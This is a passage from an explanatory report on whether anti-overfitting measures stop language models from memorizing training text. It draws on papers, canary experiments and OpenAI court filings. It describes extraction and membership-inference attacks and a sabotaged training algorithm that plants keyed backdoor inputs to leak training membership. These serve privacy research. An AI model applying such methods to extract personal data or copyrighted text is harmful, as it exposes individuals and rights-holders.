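# Does Reducing Overfitting Prevent Memorization in Large Language Models?

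## What overfitting and memorization mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous collection of documents. Most of what the model writes is new, but it occasionally reproduces a passage from those documents word for word, such as a software licence, a news article, or part of a novel. This concerns authors, because copyright may cover the passage, and people whose personal details appear in the training text.

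Overfitting means that a model fits its training data too closely, and machine learning has long had remedies for it. An obvious hypothesis is that word-for-word recall is a symptom of overfitting and that the same remedies will stop it. Two European regulatory texts treat overfitting as something developers should control. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring overfitting and memorization separately, and much of the confusion on the subject comes from using one word for both.

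### Loss and the generalization gap

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a copyright suit brought against the company by the Authors Guild and a group of authors, describes how a model learns to predict them. The training program picks an excerpt at random, for instance "drink red wine with". The model uses its current parameters to compute a probability for each word that might follow, say 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The program then checks which word actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that word's probability. It repeats this millions of times on other excerpts.

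Loss is the measure of how wrong a prediction was. The standard formula takes the probability p that the model gave to the true next token:

loss = −ln p

The loss in this example is 1.05 if the true word was "chicken" and 1.61 if it was "beef". A model that gave the right word a 99% probability would have a loss of 0.01. Training loss is the average of these losses over the training text.

Training loss alone can't show whether the model has picked up anything that carries over to other text. So developers set some documents aside, never use them to update the parameters, and compute the average loss on them from time to time. This is validation loss. (OpenAI's lawyers call it test loss, and compare it to a student's score on the real exam, with training loss as the score on practice papers.) The generalization gap is the difference between the two:

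generalization gap = validation loss − training loss

Training loss and validation loss fall together early in training. If training repeats the same text for long enough, validation loss can flatten and then rise while training loss keeps falling, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Methods for reducing overfitting are called regularization. Early stopping ends training around the point where validation loss starts to rise. Weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero throughout training, and dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them.

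Both losses are averages over a very large number of tokens, so the gap between them is a property of the model and the whole dataset, not of any single passage.

### Memorization and the prefix test

Memorization is about single passages. A model has memorized a passage if it gives that passage a far higher probability than it would have done without training on it. The comparison has an exact form, which van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, wrote as a difference of two logarithms:

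M(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x)

Here D is the training data, and P(x | D) is the probability the model gives to the passage x after training on D, averaged over several training runs because training is partly random. A score of zero means removing x from the data doesn't change its probability. A score of 10 means x is about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely when the data include it. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee on training, limits how large such a difference can be.

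Computing the score exactly as the formula defines it would require training again for every passage. Even for image models, van den Burg and Williams avoided this by splitting the data into parts, training a model without each part in turn, and computing scores for all the left-out items together. Language-model researchers do something similar, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues. Another way to avoid the repeated training is to plant random strings, known as canaries, in the training data and see how the model treats them.

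None of this helps much with a large model that its developer has already trained once, at great expense. For such models, researchers usually examine the output. They split a passage from a training document in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and check whether it produces the second. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, split fifty-token passages evenly and had the model take the single most probable token at each step. If all twenty-five tokens of the continuation match, that is verbatim recall. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training data, and found many such passages, notably software licences and other boilerplate.

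Exact matching is strict, since one changed comma is enough to fail it. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a looser test, using edit distance: the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the true continuation. The output passes if

edit distance / length of the longer text ≤ 1 − r

where r is the similarity the tester demands. At r = 0.9, a fifty-token continuation can contain up to five edits. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, allow the same five edits in fifty tokens. Output that passes only the looser test is near-verbatim recall. For a sense of what it looks like, Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, reprints the closing scene of the first Harry Potter book as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced it. The model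 adds or drops a word here and there, and no reader would take it for a different text, but an exact test would register a failure at every slip.

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage it has memorized. Cooper describes memorization as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs. A model can memorize a passage that no practical prompt can extract, so a failed prefix test doesn't show that the passage wasn't memorized.

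### What a match proves

A model can guess some text correctly without having memorized it. One that has never seen a particular numbered list can still continue it from 1, 2, 3, and a naive prefix test would count this as memorization.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove all recalled text from the training data. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch, ran the prefix test on the opening of every training document, deleted each passage that a model had completed, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages, partly because the deletion had left near-copies in the data. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly overlapped with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Other completions followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that a model can extend on its own.

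Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can complete a text that was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy is training data for any practical purpose, and the fall from 40% to 1% mostly supports them. The 1% is not a clean estimate of how often models guess, because the harsher filter may also have removed the examples that taught the model predictable patterns.

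Cooper and colleagues measure guessing directly, by running the same test on text the model can't have memorized. They start with a deliberately flawed test that asks the model to repeat a passage given in the prompt. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages that postdate its training. It was copying from the prompt both times, so the first result isn't evidence of recall.

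The same mistake turns up in more serious methods. One published procedure searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a model emit a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. After loosening the success condition slightly, Cooper and colleagues got the procedure to work on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. It also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the summer of 2026, years after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this procedure can't show that it did.

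Their own test goes as follows. Pick a tolerable false-positive rate in advance. Collect N control passages from the same source as the passages under test, in the same format and at the same length, but dated after the model's training data end. Score every passage in the same way, for instance by the probability the model gives to the whole true continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Then, for a passage s, compute

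p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and claim memorization only if p is no greater than the chosen rate. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 1%, s has to beat the fiftieth-highest control. If the controls really are a fair match, an unseen passage will pass at most 1% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia and found that longer continuations gave much better evidence of memorization. They gave the model fifty-token prefixes from 5,000 training passages and from 5,000 later passages that served as controls. With ten-token continuations, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so predictability alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. With fifty-token continuations, it completed only 0.74% of the training passages and just 0.04% of the controls, and those false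 positives came from a single control that proved not to be new text. When the researchers used probability scores instead and held false positives to about 0.1%, they could attribute 2.64% of the fifty-token continuations to memorization, but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

This is why fifty tokens, roughly 37 English words, has become the usual minimum for a claim of extraction. The minimum matters in Cooper's critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), in which Xinyue Liu and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled over a hundred generations for every excerpt, so the generated text is something like a hundred times as long as the book. Five words of ordinary prose will turn up by chance in that much text. Cooper objects to the percentage but accepts that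 the longest matches in the study, some of them hundreds of words, are real extraction.

The matched comparison controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many memorized passages it misses. It also depends on finding fair controls, which is sometimes impossible. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the control, after removing its quotations from older works. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability that any passage of the newer book reached. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the threshold was never above 10⁻²¹ for any book they tested, and a passage with that probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of the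 novel would come out verbatim. Cooper and colleagues now use the term "extractable memorization" only for passages that exceed the threshold and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts. The distinction matters because a training technique could lower the 12.3% without changing most of the 68.5%.

### Two meanings of "overfitting"

A well-known description of memorization as a malfunction appears in "OpenAI and journalism" (OpenAI, 2024), a post the company published in January 2024 in answer to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. The post calls memorization "a rare failure of the learning process" that is more common when the same content appears several times in the training data. A heading describes regurgitation, the reproduction of training text in a model's output, as "a rare bug" that the company was working to drive to zero. The post doesn't mention overfitting,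 but it makes the link attractive because it suggests that a model that learns properly takes away concepts, and that recall happens when learning goes wrong.

The link itself appeared seven weeks later in OpenAI's (2024) brief seeking to dismiss parts of the suit, where the lawyers wrote that regurgitation is "sometimes referred to as unintended 'memorization' or 'overfitting'". This loose usage is common. It counts every recalled passage as overfitting, regardless of the validation loss at the end of training. "Less overfitting means less memorization" is then true by definition, so no experiment could count against it and it gives engineers no practical guidance.

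If overfitting means that a model does better on its training data than on new data, the same sentence is an empirical claim that might be false. Van den Burg and Williams, whose paper is the brief's source for its account of regurgitation, distinguish overfitting from memorization. They call overfitting a "global" property of a model, typically caused by training for too long or with too high a learning rate. The memorization they study is local. A model can memorize in a region where it has seen few examples while generalizing well elsewhere, and overtraining need not be the cause.

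Researchers are not always consistent about this either. Where their survey defines terms, Xiong and colleagues write that verbatim memorization often arises from heavy duplication "or overfitting". Later, summarizing work on how memorization grows with model size and training time, they write that it "is not an artifact of overfitting". They also list the influence of learning rate and regularization among the things the field understands poorly, which seems the fairest of the three remarks.

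OpenAI's September 2026 memorandum explains memorization more fully than the company's 2024 statements. It attributes memorization to a model encountering the same words hundreds of times in different places and learning them as a common pattern, like an idiom or the opening of the Gettysburg Address. OpenAI's lawyers call the regurgitation of a book or article in this way "highly atypical". They also concede that "nothing in the pretraining process allows a model to distinguish" wording that is common because of how the language works from wording that is common because a particular book is popular. This concession is hard to reconcile with the phrase "failure of the learning process". If they are right, this regurgitation results from the normal learning process and is unwelcome only because of who owns the text.

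The memorandum groups OpenAI's countermeasures into four categories. De-duplication removes repeated text from the training data. Training optimizations include dropout and weight decay, which OpenAI says "encourage the model to focus on broad, generalizable patterns". Further training teaches the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and a filter screens its output. These last two measures affect what users see but don't necessarily change what the model has memorized.

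According to the memorandum, OpenAI's expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' books and found 14 instances, most of them 32 words or shorter. This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely receive such passages with the refusals and the filter in place, but weak evidence about memorization. The plaintiffs' expert used more than five million prompts, most of which gave the models passages from the books and told them to continue, and got one unbroken run of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*.

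OpenAI lists dropout and weight decay as one measure among several and does not say they would be enough by themselves. The stronger claim that would justify treating overfitting as the thing to control is that if a developer keeps the generalization gap small, or stops training before validation loss starts rising, the model will recall its training passages no more often than it correctly guesses matched passages it never saw. A model would refute this claim if its validation loss was still falling when training stopped, yet it completed fifty-token passages from its training data far more often than comparable new ones.

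## Why a small gap between training and test loss can hide memorized text

The generalization gap is an average over the whole dataset, so a model could have a very small gap and still recall a few of its training documents. How tightly the gap limits memorization is partly a mathematical question, and much of the work on it comes from privacy researchers, who want to know when an outsider can tell whose data a model was trained on.

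### What the gap gives an attacker

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the example and doesn't need to extract it, but the attack can still do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

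Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game. A developer trains a model on n examples drawn at random from some population. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives one of those n examples or a fresh draw from the population. The attacker can query the model and must guess which it is. The attacker's score is

advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

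This score equals the share of training examples the attacker recognizes minus the share of fresh examples the attacker mistakes for training examples. Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

Now take a crude attacker who knows only that the loss never exceeds some bound B. Given an example with loss ℓ, this attacker answers "new" with probability ℓ/B. Averaged over new examples, the chance of that answer is the average loss on new data divided by B. Averaged over training examples, it is the training loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

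advantage = generalization gap / B

For a classifier whose loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the advantage equals the gap. If the classifier gets 95% of its training examples right and 75% of new ones, the attacker has an advantage of 0.20 and guesses correctly 60% of the time.

Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, since a large gap helps even this simple attacker. But the formula covers only this attacker, and a better one may learn much more from the same model.

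Yeom and colleagues prove that an attacker can identify training examples without overfitting, using a training algorithm designed to help the attacker. For each training example, the algorithm uses a secret key to compute a strange input and a matching answer, and plants the pair in the model. An attacker with the key can compute the strange input for any example and check whether the model returns the matching answer, which shows whether the example was in the training data. The model behaves as before on ordinary inputs, so the gap barely changes, yet the attacker's advantage is close to 1. The researchers tried a version of this on image networks, and it worked with very little loss of accuracy.

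That proof relies on sabotage, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes an attack that works without sabotage. It targets unusual records, those with a unique effect on the model, and compares reference models trained with such a record against others trained without it. The attack identified training records even in models that generalized well.

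More recent experiments suggest that the gap matters a great deal but doesn't fully determine how well an attack works. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) covers more than 1,000 models and measures how many training examples an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of new ones. The number identified rose clearly with the gap, but it differed by up to ten times between models with the same gap. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that measures against overfitting largely removed the advantage of one of the strongest attacks without making the model less useful. So reducing overfitting helps against membership inference in general, but whether it protects the few most exposed examples is a separate question.

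### A thousand documents among ten million

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 million documents of equal length. Without memorization the average loss would be 2.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The model memorizes 1,000 of the documents, and their loss falls to 0.1. The average training loss falls by

1,000 × (2.5 − 0.1) / 10,000,000 = 0.00024 nats

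or about 0.01%. For the memorized documents the change is enormous. The probability of a fifty-token passage goes from e^−125, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵, to e^−5, or roughly one in 150. Someone who supplied the preceding text and sampled a few hundred continuations would probably get the passage word for word.

The developer could not realistically notice this in the gap. If loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and the validation set has 10,000 documents, the validation loss is uncertain by about 0.005 nats, which is twenty times the effect on the gap.

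If we cap the loss at 10 nats per token, the formula gives the crude attacker an advantage of 0.000024, which means it guesses correctly 50.0012% of the time. A second attacker could flag only documents with a loss below 0.2 as training data. It would catch all 1,000 memorized documents and, provided no unseen document scores that low, would be right about every document it flagged. Its advantage would still be only 0.0001, because it learns nothing about the other 9,999,000 training documents.

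An exact relation lies behind the example. A new document is simply one that the model did not train on, so the expected loss on new documents equals the loss that training documents would have, on average, if the developer had left each of them out in turn. Subtract the training loss, and the gap turns out to be the average drop in loss that documents owe to their own presence in the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves the equivalent for classifiers: average memorization equals the error on new data minus the error on training data. (The published lemma has the two errors the wrong way round.)

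If training on a document never makes it less probable, a small gap does limit memorization, because the share of documents whose loss drops by d or more can't exceed the gap divided by d. With a gap of 0.01 nats, at most 0.42% of documents can have a drop of 2.4 nats or more. In a collection of 10 million, that could still be about 42,000 memorized documents. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) uses the term tail memorization for cases where the loss on rare text drops far more than the mean. Differential privacy can offer a guarantee that the gap can't because it limits the effect of every single item.

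Even this limit covers only documents that make a difference individually. If a software licence appears in the training data hundreds of times, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing. The validation set will probably contain copies too, in which case memorizing the licence lowers both losses and barely changes the gap between them.

Something close to the worked example happens in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022) found that across fine-tuning methods, a larger gap went with a more successful membership attack, as the formula would suggest. But it also found a "memorization only" phase of training, in which the attack kept improving while validation loss and the gap hardly changed.

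### Why fitting rare examples can lower the error on new ones

The argument so far is that a small gap permits memorization. Feldman goes further, arguing that a model may have to memorize to do well on new data. If so, a developer who tunes a model for the best results on new data selects for memorization.

Feldman's argument is about classifiers memorizing the labels of individual examples. As with passages, the score compares training with and without the example, but it is the difference between the plain probabilities of the correct label, so it can't exceed 1.

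The key assumption is that data have a long tail, meaning that they include many kinds of example that are each rare. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, include common species in plain view and a great many rare species seen from odd angles. A dataset of n photographs will contain some of these kinds exactly once. If such a kind is so rare that it will practically never appear again, memorizing its label is useless. If it makes up about 1/n of all photographs, it will keep appearing, and memorizing its label will let the model label later photographs of that kind correctly. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the best policy is to memorize the label in both.

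The bound puts a price on doing otherwise:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The chance of seeing a kind exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has been seen exactly once, and each such example that the model fails to fit adds τ₁ to its error on new data.

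Feldman considers a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies roughly follow). About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind, and the expected frequency of such a kind, τ₁, is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. With ten classes, a model that guesses on new examples of these kinds gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a minimum achievable error of about 15%.

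The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner doesn't know in advance which kinds are common. It needn't know the overall shape of the frequency distribution either, since the best strategy is the same whatever the shape.
- The label of an unseen kind is hard to infer from the other examples. If the learner could infer it, there would be no need to memorize.
- All examples of a kind share a label, and learning the label of one carries over, at least in part, to the rest.
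- Kinds with a frequency near 1/n make up a substantial part of the data. Feldman shows that without them the cost of not memorizing is negligible.
- The labels are mostly right. Some noise is tolerable, but it reduces the cost of not fitting an example.

In this model, the learner with the lowest error on new data also has a large gap, because it gets every training label right but must guess about kinds of examples it has never seen. It is overfitted by that measure, yet early stopping would not remove the memorization, since its error on new data was still falling. Limiting memorization also hurts some groups more than others. In one of Feldman's examples, a limit raises error by 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

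### Testing the argument on images

The theory predicts that many training examples each noticeably improve a model's answers on a few similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on labelled photographs. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on the smaller CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. Some models had trained on any given image and others had not, so the same set of models could be used to estimate the effect of every image.

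About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4%, only modestly more than the 2.6% drop from removing the same number at random. Matched pairs provide much stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended on a single training image.

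Removing only the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 images, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. Some of the effect is an artifact, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and these usually showed similar-looking objects in different photographs. The long-tail argument therefore has good support for image classifiers.

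### From labels to wording

Predicting the next token is also a kind of classification, so part of the argument should apply to language models. A model that has read once that a small town lies on a certain river will predict better when the town comes up again, so a model that ignored every fact it saw only once would do worse on new text.

Recalling the sentence word for word takes much more information than recalling a label. A label in a ten-class problem holds at most 3.3 bits, while fifty tokens at 2.5 nats each hold about 180 bits. Most of those bits record how one author happened to phrase something, and it's not obvious why they would help a model predict anyone else's text.

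In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that a model sometimes has to store irrelevant details of its training data to be accurate. They describe simple prediction problems, some of them variants of next-symbol prediction, in which every sufficiently accurate learner, whatever the type of model, has to encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task. But they constructed these problems for the proof. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, calls it unclear how far the theoretical necessity of memorization extends to more typical datasets, which seems right.

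Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test on real text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's counterfactual memorization is the share of its tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the share that models not trained on it predict correctly. Text in capital letters, tables and foreign languages scored highest, followed by news reports of specific events.

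Zhang and colleagues also found that memorizing a document helped with other documents, as Feldman's theory requires, but mainly when the other document was nearly the same text. The largest effect they list, 0.378, was on a validation document identical to the training document except for "http" in place of "https" in its web address. The effect was 0.12 for a news agency story that appeared on two websites. The benefit dropped for the most heavily memorized documents, many of which were low-quality text. These results suggest that memorizing wording helps much less than memorizing labels. However, the models were small, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger ones would also benefit from documents that share a meaning but no wording. They also trained for 60 passes over the data, though validation accuracy began to fall after about five, so the scores come from heavily overfitted models.

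Counterfactual scores miss recall of heavily duplicated text, which prefix tests find most easily. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), because models that had not trained on one copy had usually trained on another. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with exact removal. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a new model was trained without any verbatim copy of 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B could complete, and it still completed a significant fraction of them. A low counterfactual score can therefore mean that the model hasn't learned a document's wording, or that it learned the wording from somewhere else.

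The other drawback is the compute required, although *TRAP* (2026) describes a way to get an unbiased but noisy estimate from only two models, each trained on one half of the data.

### Strong membership tests on language models

Membership inference on large language models mostly failed before 2025. *Position* (2026) summarizes one well-known result, in which attacks on the Pythia family of open models barely beat guessing, and attributes it to huge datasets and only about one training pass over the data. But those attacks were weak because they did not use reference models to estimate the expected loss on each document.

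Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran a strong version of the attack. They trained over 4,000 models with a GPT-2-like design, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million documents each. For every target model, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a common pool, so each document was in the training data of some reference models but not others. The attack checks which of these two groups the target model's loss on the document resembles.

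AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that a random training document gets a higher membership score than a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After a single pass over a dataset of the recommended size, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Repetition made the attack stronger. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

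On average, the extra training passes left documents more exposed. But when Hayes and colleagues allowed only a very small false positive rate, which leaves just the most exposed documents, the attack sometimes caught fewer of them after later passes than after earlier ones. If overfitting were all that mattered, the extra passes should have exposed every kind of document more.

They then checked whether the documents most exposed to the attack were also easy to extract. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest membership scores for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training documents. The researchers gave the model the first fifty tokens of each of these and computed the probability of the next fifty. The easiest continuation to extract had a probability of about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it. Training on a document can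 evidently change a model's outputs slightly, enough for a careful attacker to detect, without making the model able to reproduce the document.

These results are good evidence that average leakage is limited when a model of this size sees each document once. They are weaker evidence about rare cases of verbatim recall. Hayes and colleagues tested for extraction only among the documents with the highest membership scores. Text that appears many times would tend to score low, because the reference models would have seen it too. AUC is also an average. If an attack ranked the 1,000 memorized documents in the earlier example above every unseen document but could only guess about the rest, its AUC would be 0.50005.

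## Early stopping, weight decay and dropout tested on planted secrets

A model can memorize text even when the gap between its training and test loss is small, but the usual remedies for overfitting might still reduce memorization. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the first direct test of this in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a secret in the training data, trained language models with and without each remedy, and measured how well the models had learned the secret.

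A typical canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the digits drawn at random. Nothing else in the data helps a model predict the digits, so canaries avoid the problem of lucky guesses. Learning the digits doesn't help with any other text, so Feldman's argument that memorizing rare examples can improve generalization doesn't apply to canaries.

### From rank to exposure

The probability that a model gives to a canary means little by itself, since it depends on the model and on the wording around the digits. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare it with the probabilities of all the canaries they could have planted but didn't. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so there are a billion possible sentences. The canary's rank is its position when these sentences are sorted from most to least probable.

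Suppose an attacker wants the number. Without the model, the attacker guesses at random and needs about half a billion attempts on average. With the model, the attacker works down the sorted list and reaches the canary after as many attempts as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

(number of candidates / 2) / rank

Taking the logarithm to base 2, and adding 1 to get rid of the half, gives the measure:

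exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit canary ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and one ranked first has the maximum, 29.9. A model that never saw the canary would typically rank it near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary. In one model, the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

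Scoring a billion strings is slow, so Carlini and colleagues usually score a sample, fit a curve and estimate what share of all candidates would score better than the canary. The resulting exposure estimate has no upper limit, and a value well above 30 means that the canary scores clearly better than every other candidate. A search algorithm recovered nine-digit canaries whenever the estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

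Exposure also detects secrets that a prefix test would miss. The model that ranked 281265017 first gave 0 as the most likely digit after "The random number is", so a test that takes the most probable character at each step would have got the first digit wrong. A search that compares whole strings found a canary in a model of the same kind in only about 100,000 queries, although it required access to the model's probabilities and knowledge of the secret's format.

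### The best model was also the most exposed

For most of these experiments, Carlini and colleagues used a small recurrent network, a type of language model that was common before the transformers behind today's large models. The network had about 600,000 parameters and predicted text one character at a time. They trained it on the Penn Treebank, 5 megabytes of financial news. It was too small to overfit that much text, so they used only 5% of the data for the overfitting tests.

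On the reduced data, test loss reached its lowest point at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), and the model overfitted after that. Exposure rose quickly and also peaked at epoch 10, when the canary ranked first among all the candidates. A developer who stopped training at the lowest test loss would therefore have chosen the version of the model that exposed the secret most. Over thirty more epochs of overfitting, the estimated exposure fell slightly, but the canary stayed in first place.

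Early stopping doesn't help here because memorizing the canary barely changes the loss. Predicting its nine random digits perfectly lowers the total training loss by 9 × ln 10, or about 21 nats. Averaged over some 250,000 characters of training text, that is a drop of 0.00008. The test data don't contain the canary, so learning it doesn't change the test loss. To prevent memorization, the developer would have had to stop much sooner and accept a worse model. In a run on 10% of the data, exposure was already 3 after one epoch and 8 after three.

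Carlini and colleagues also tested real secrets. They trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and stopped each at its lowest validation loss. The emails contained credit card and social security numbers, and the search algorithm extracted three of the ten that the researchers list.

They infer that unintended memorization "seems to be a necessary component of training", but their own data make that look too strong. In another experiment they varied the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update of its parameters. Models of the same size reached similar test loss whatever the batch size, but for the largest models average exposure was 6.4 with batches of 16 and 35.4 with batches of 128. An attacker could recover the canary from the models trained with batches of 128 but would learn little from those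 trained with batches of 16, and a developer couldn't tell them apart by test loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker version of this effect in transformers, where smaller batches modestly reduced verbatim recall for the same amount of computation.

### Weight decay, dropout and quantization

On the full Treebank, neither weight decay nor dropout improved the network or reduced memorization. That isn't surprising, because the network wasn't overfitting. So the 5% sample is the fairer test.

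On that sample, weight decay reduced overfitting and lowered validation loss, but Carlini and colleagues saw no effect on the canary's exposure. They also tested dropout rates from 0% to 90%, training ten models at each rate to average out the noise. Test accuracy was about the same at rates up to 20% and fell at rates above 30%. Dropout produced no statistically significant reduction in memorization.

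They also tried quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrank the network from 2.4 megabytes to 0.6, much less than the 1.7 megabytes the compressed Treebank takes up. Loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary was still the most probable candidate and still extractable. The smaller network could not hold a copy of its training data, but it evidently could still store a nine-digit number, which takes only 30 bits. Of the defences in the paper, only differentially private training eliminated the exposure.

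Weight decay probably has some effect on memorization. In the Pythia models, weight decay updates tend to work against highly duplicated memorized sequences throughout training, according to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026). The proposed explanation is that repeated exposure keeps the model from forgetting these sequences. If so, weight decay weakens a memorized string slightly at every step, and the string survives if it reappears often enough.

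Dropout has become less common in training large models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that recent open models such as LLaMA don't report using it. In its experiments with Pythia models and BERT, an older language model, the versions trained without dropout were the most capable on every measure. OpenAI's memorandum lists dropout among the company's measures against memorization. If the Treebank result carries over to large models, a developer who adds dropout to prevent memorization loses some capability and gets little protection.

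### Smart Compose

One experiment in the paper suggests the opposite. Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence as the user writes an email, on the emails of millions of people. The network had millions of parameters and learned from billions of word sequences. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries of five or seven random words between one and 10,000 times, and assumed that an attacker would know the first two and last two words.

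The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest canaries, which appeared about once in a billion sequences. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, meaning the canary was about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative but still far from extractable. The maximum exposure for three unknown words from a vocabulary of 30,000 would be about 45. Carlini and colleagues attributed the low values to the huge amount of data, which meant the model saw each canary less often than a model trained for many epochs would.

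This result supports the hypothesis that preventing overfitting prevents memorization. Plenty of data and few passes are the best protection against overfitting, and here they also kept strings that appeared only once from being memorized. But the network was tiny relative to its training data, and it did show some memorization of canaries that appeared thousands of times.

### Three other regularizers on small transformers

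If weight decay and dropout fail to prevent memorization, they may just be the wrong regularizers. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) tested three others on small four-layer transformers that were already trained with weight decay.

- Spectral norm regularization penalizes parameters that make the output very sensitive to small changes in the input.
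- Loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss in each batch, on the theory that a model memorizes text it finds hard to predict.
- Example-tied dropout assigns each training example a few parameters of its own and deletes them after training, in the hope that whatever is specific to the example ends up there. It had worked for image classifiers.

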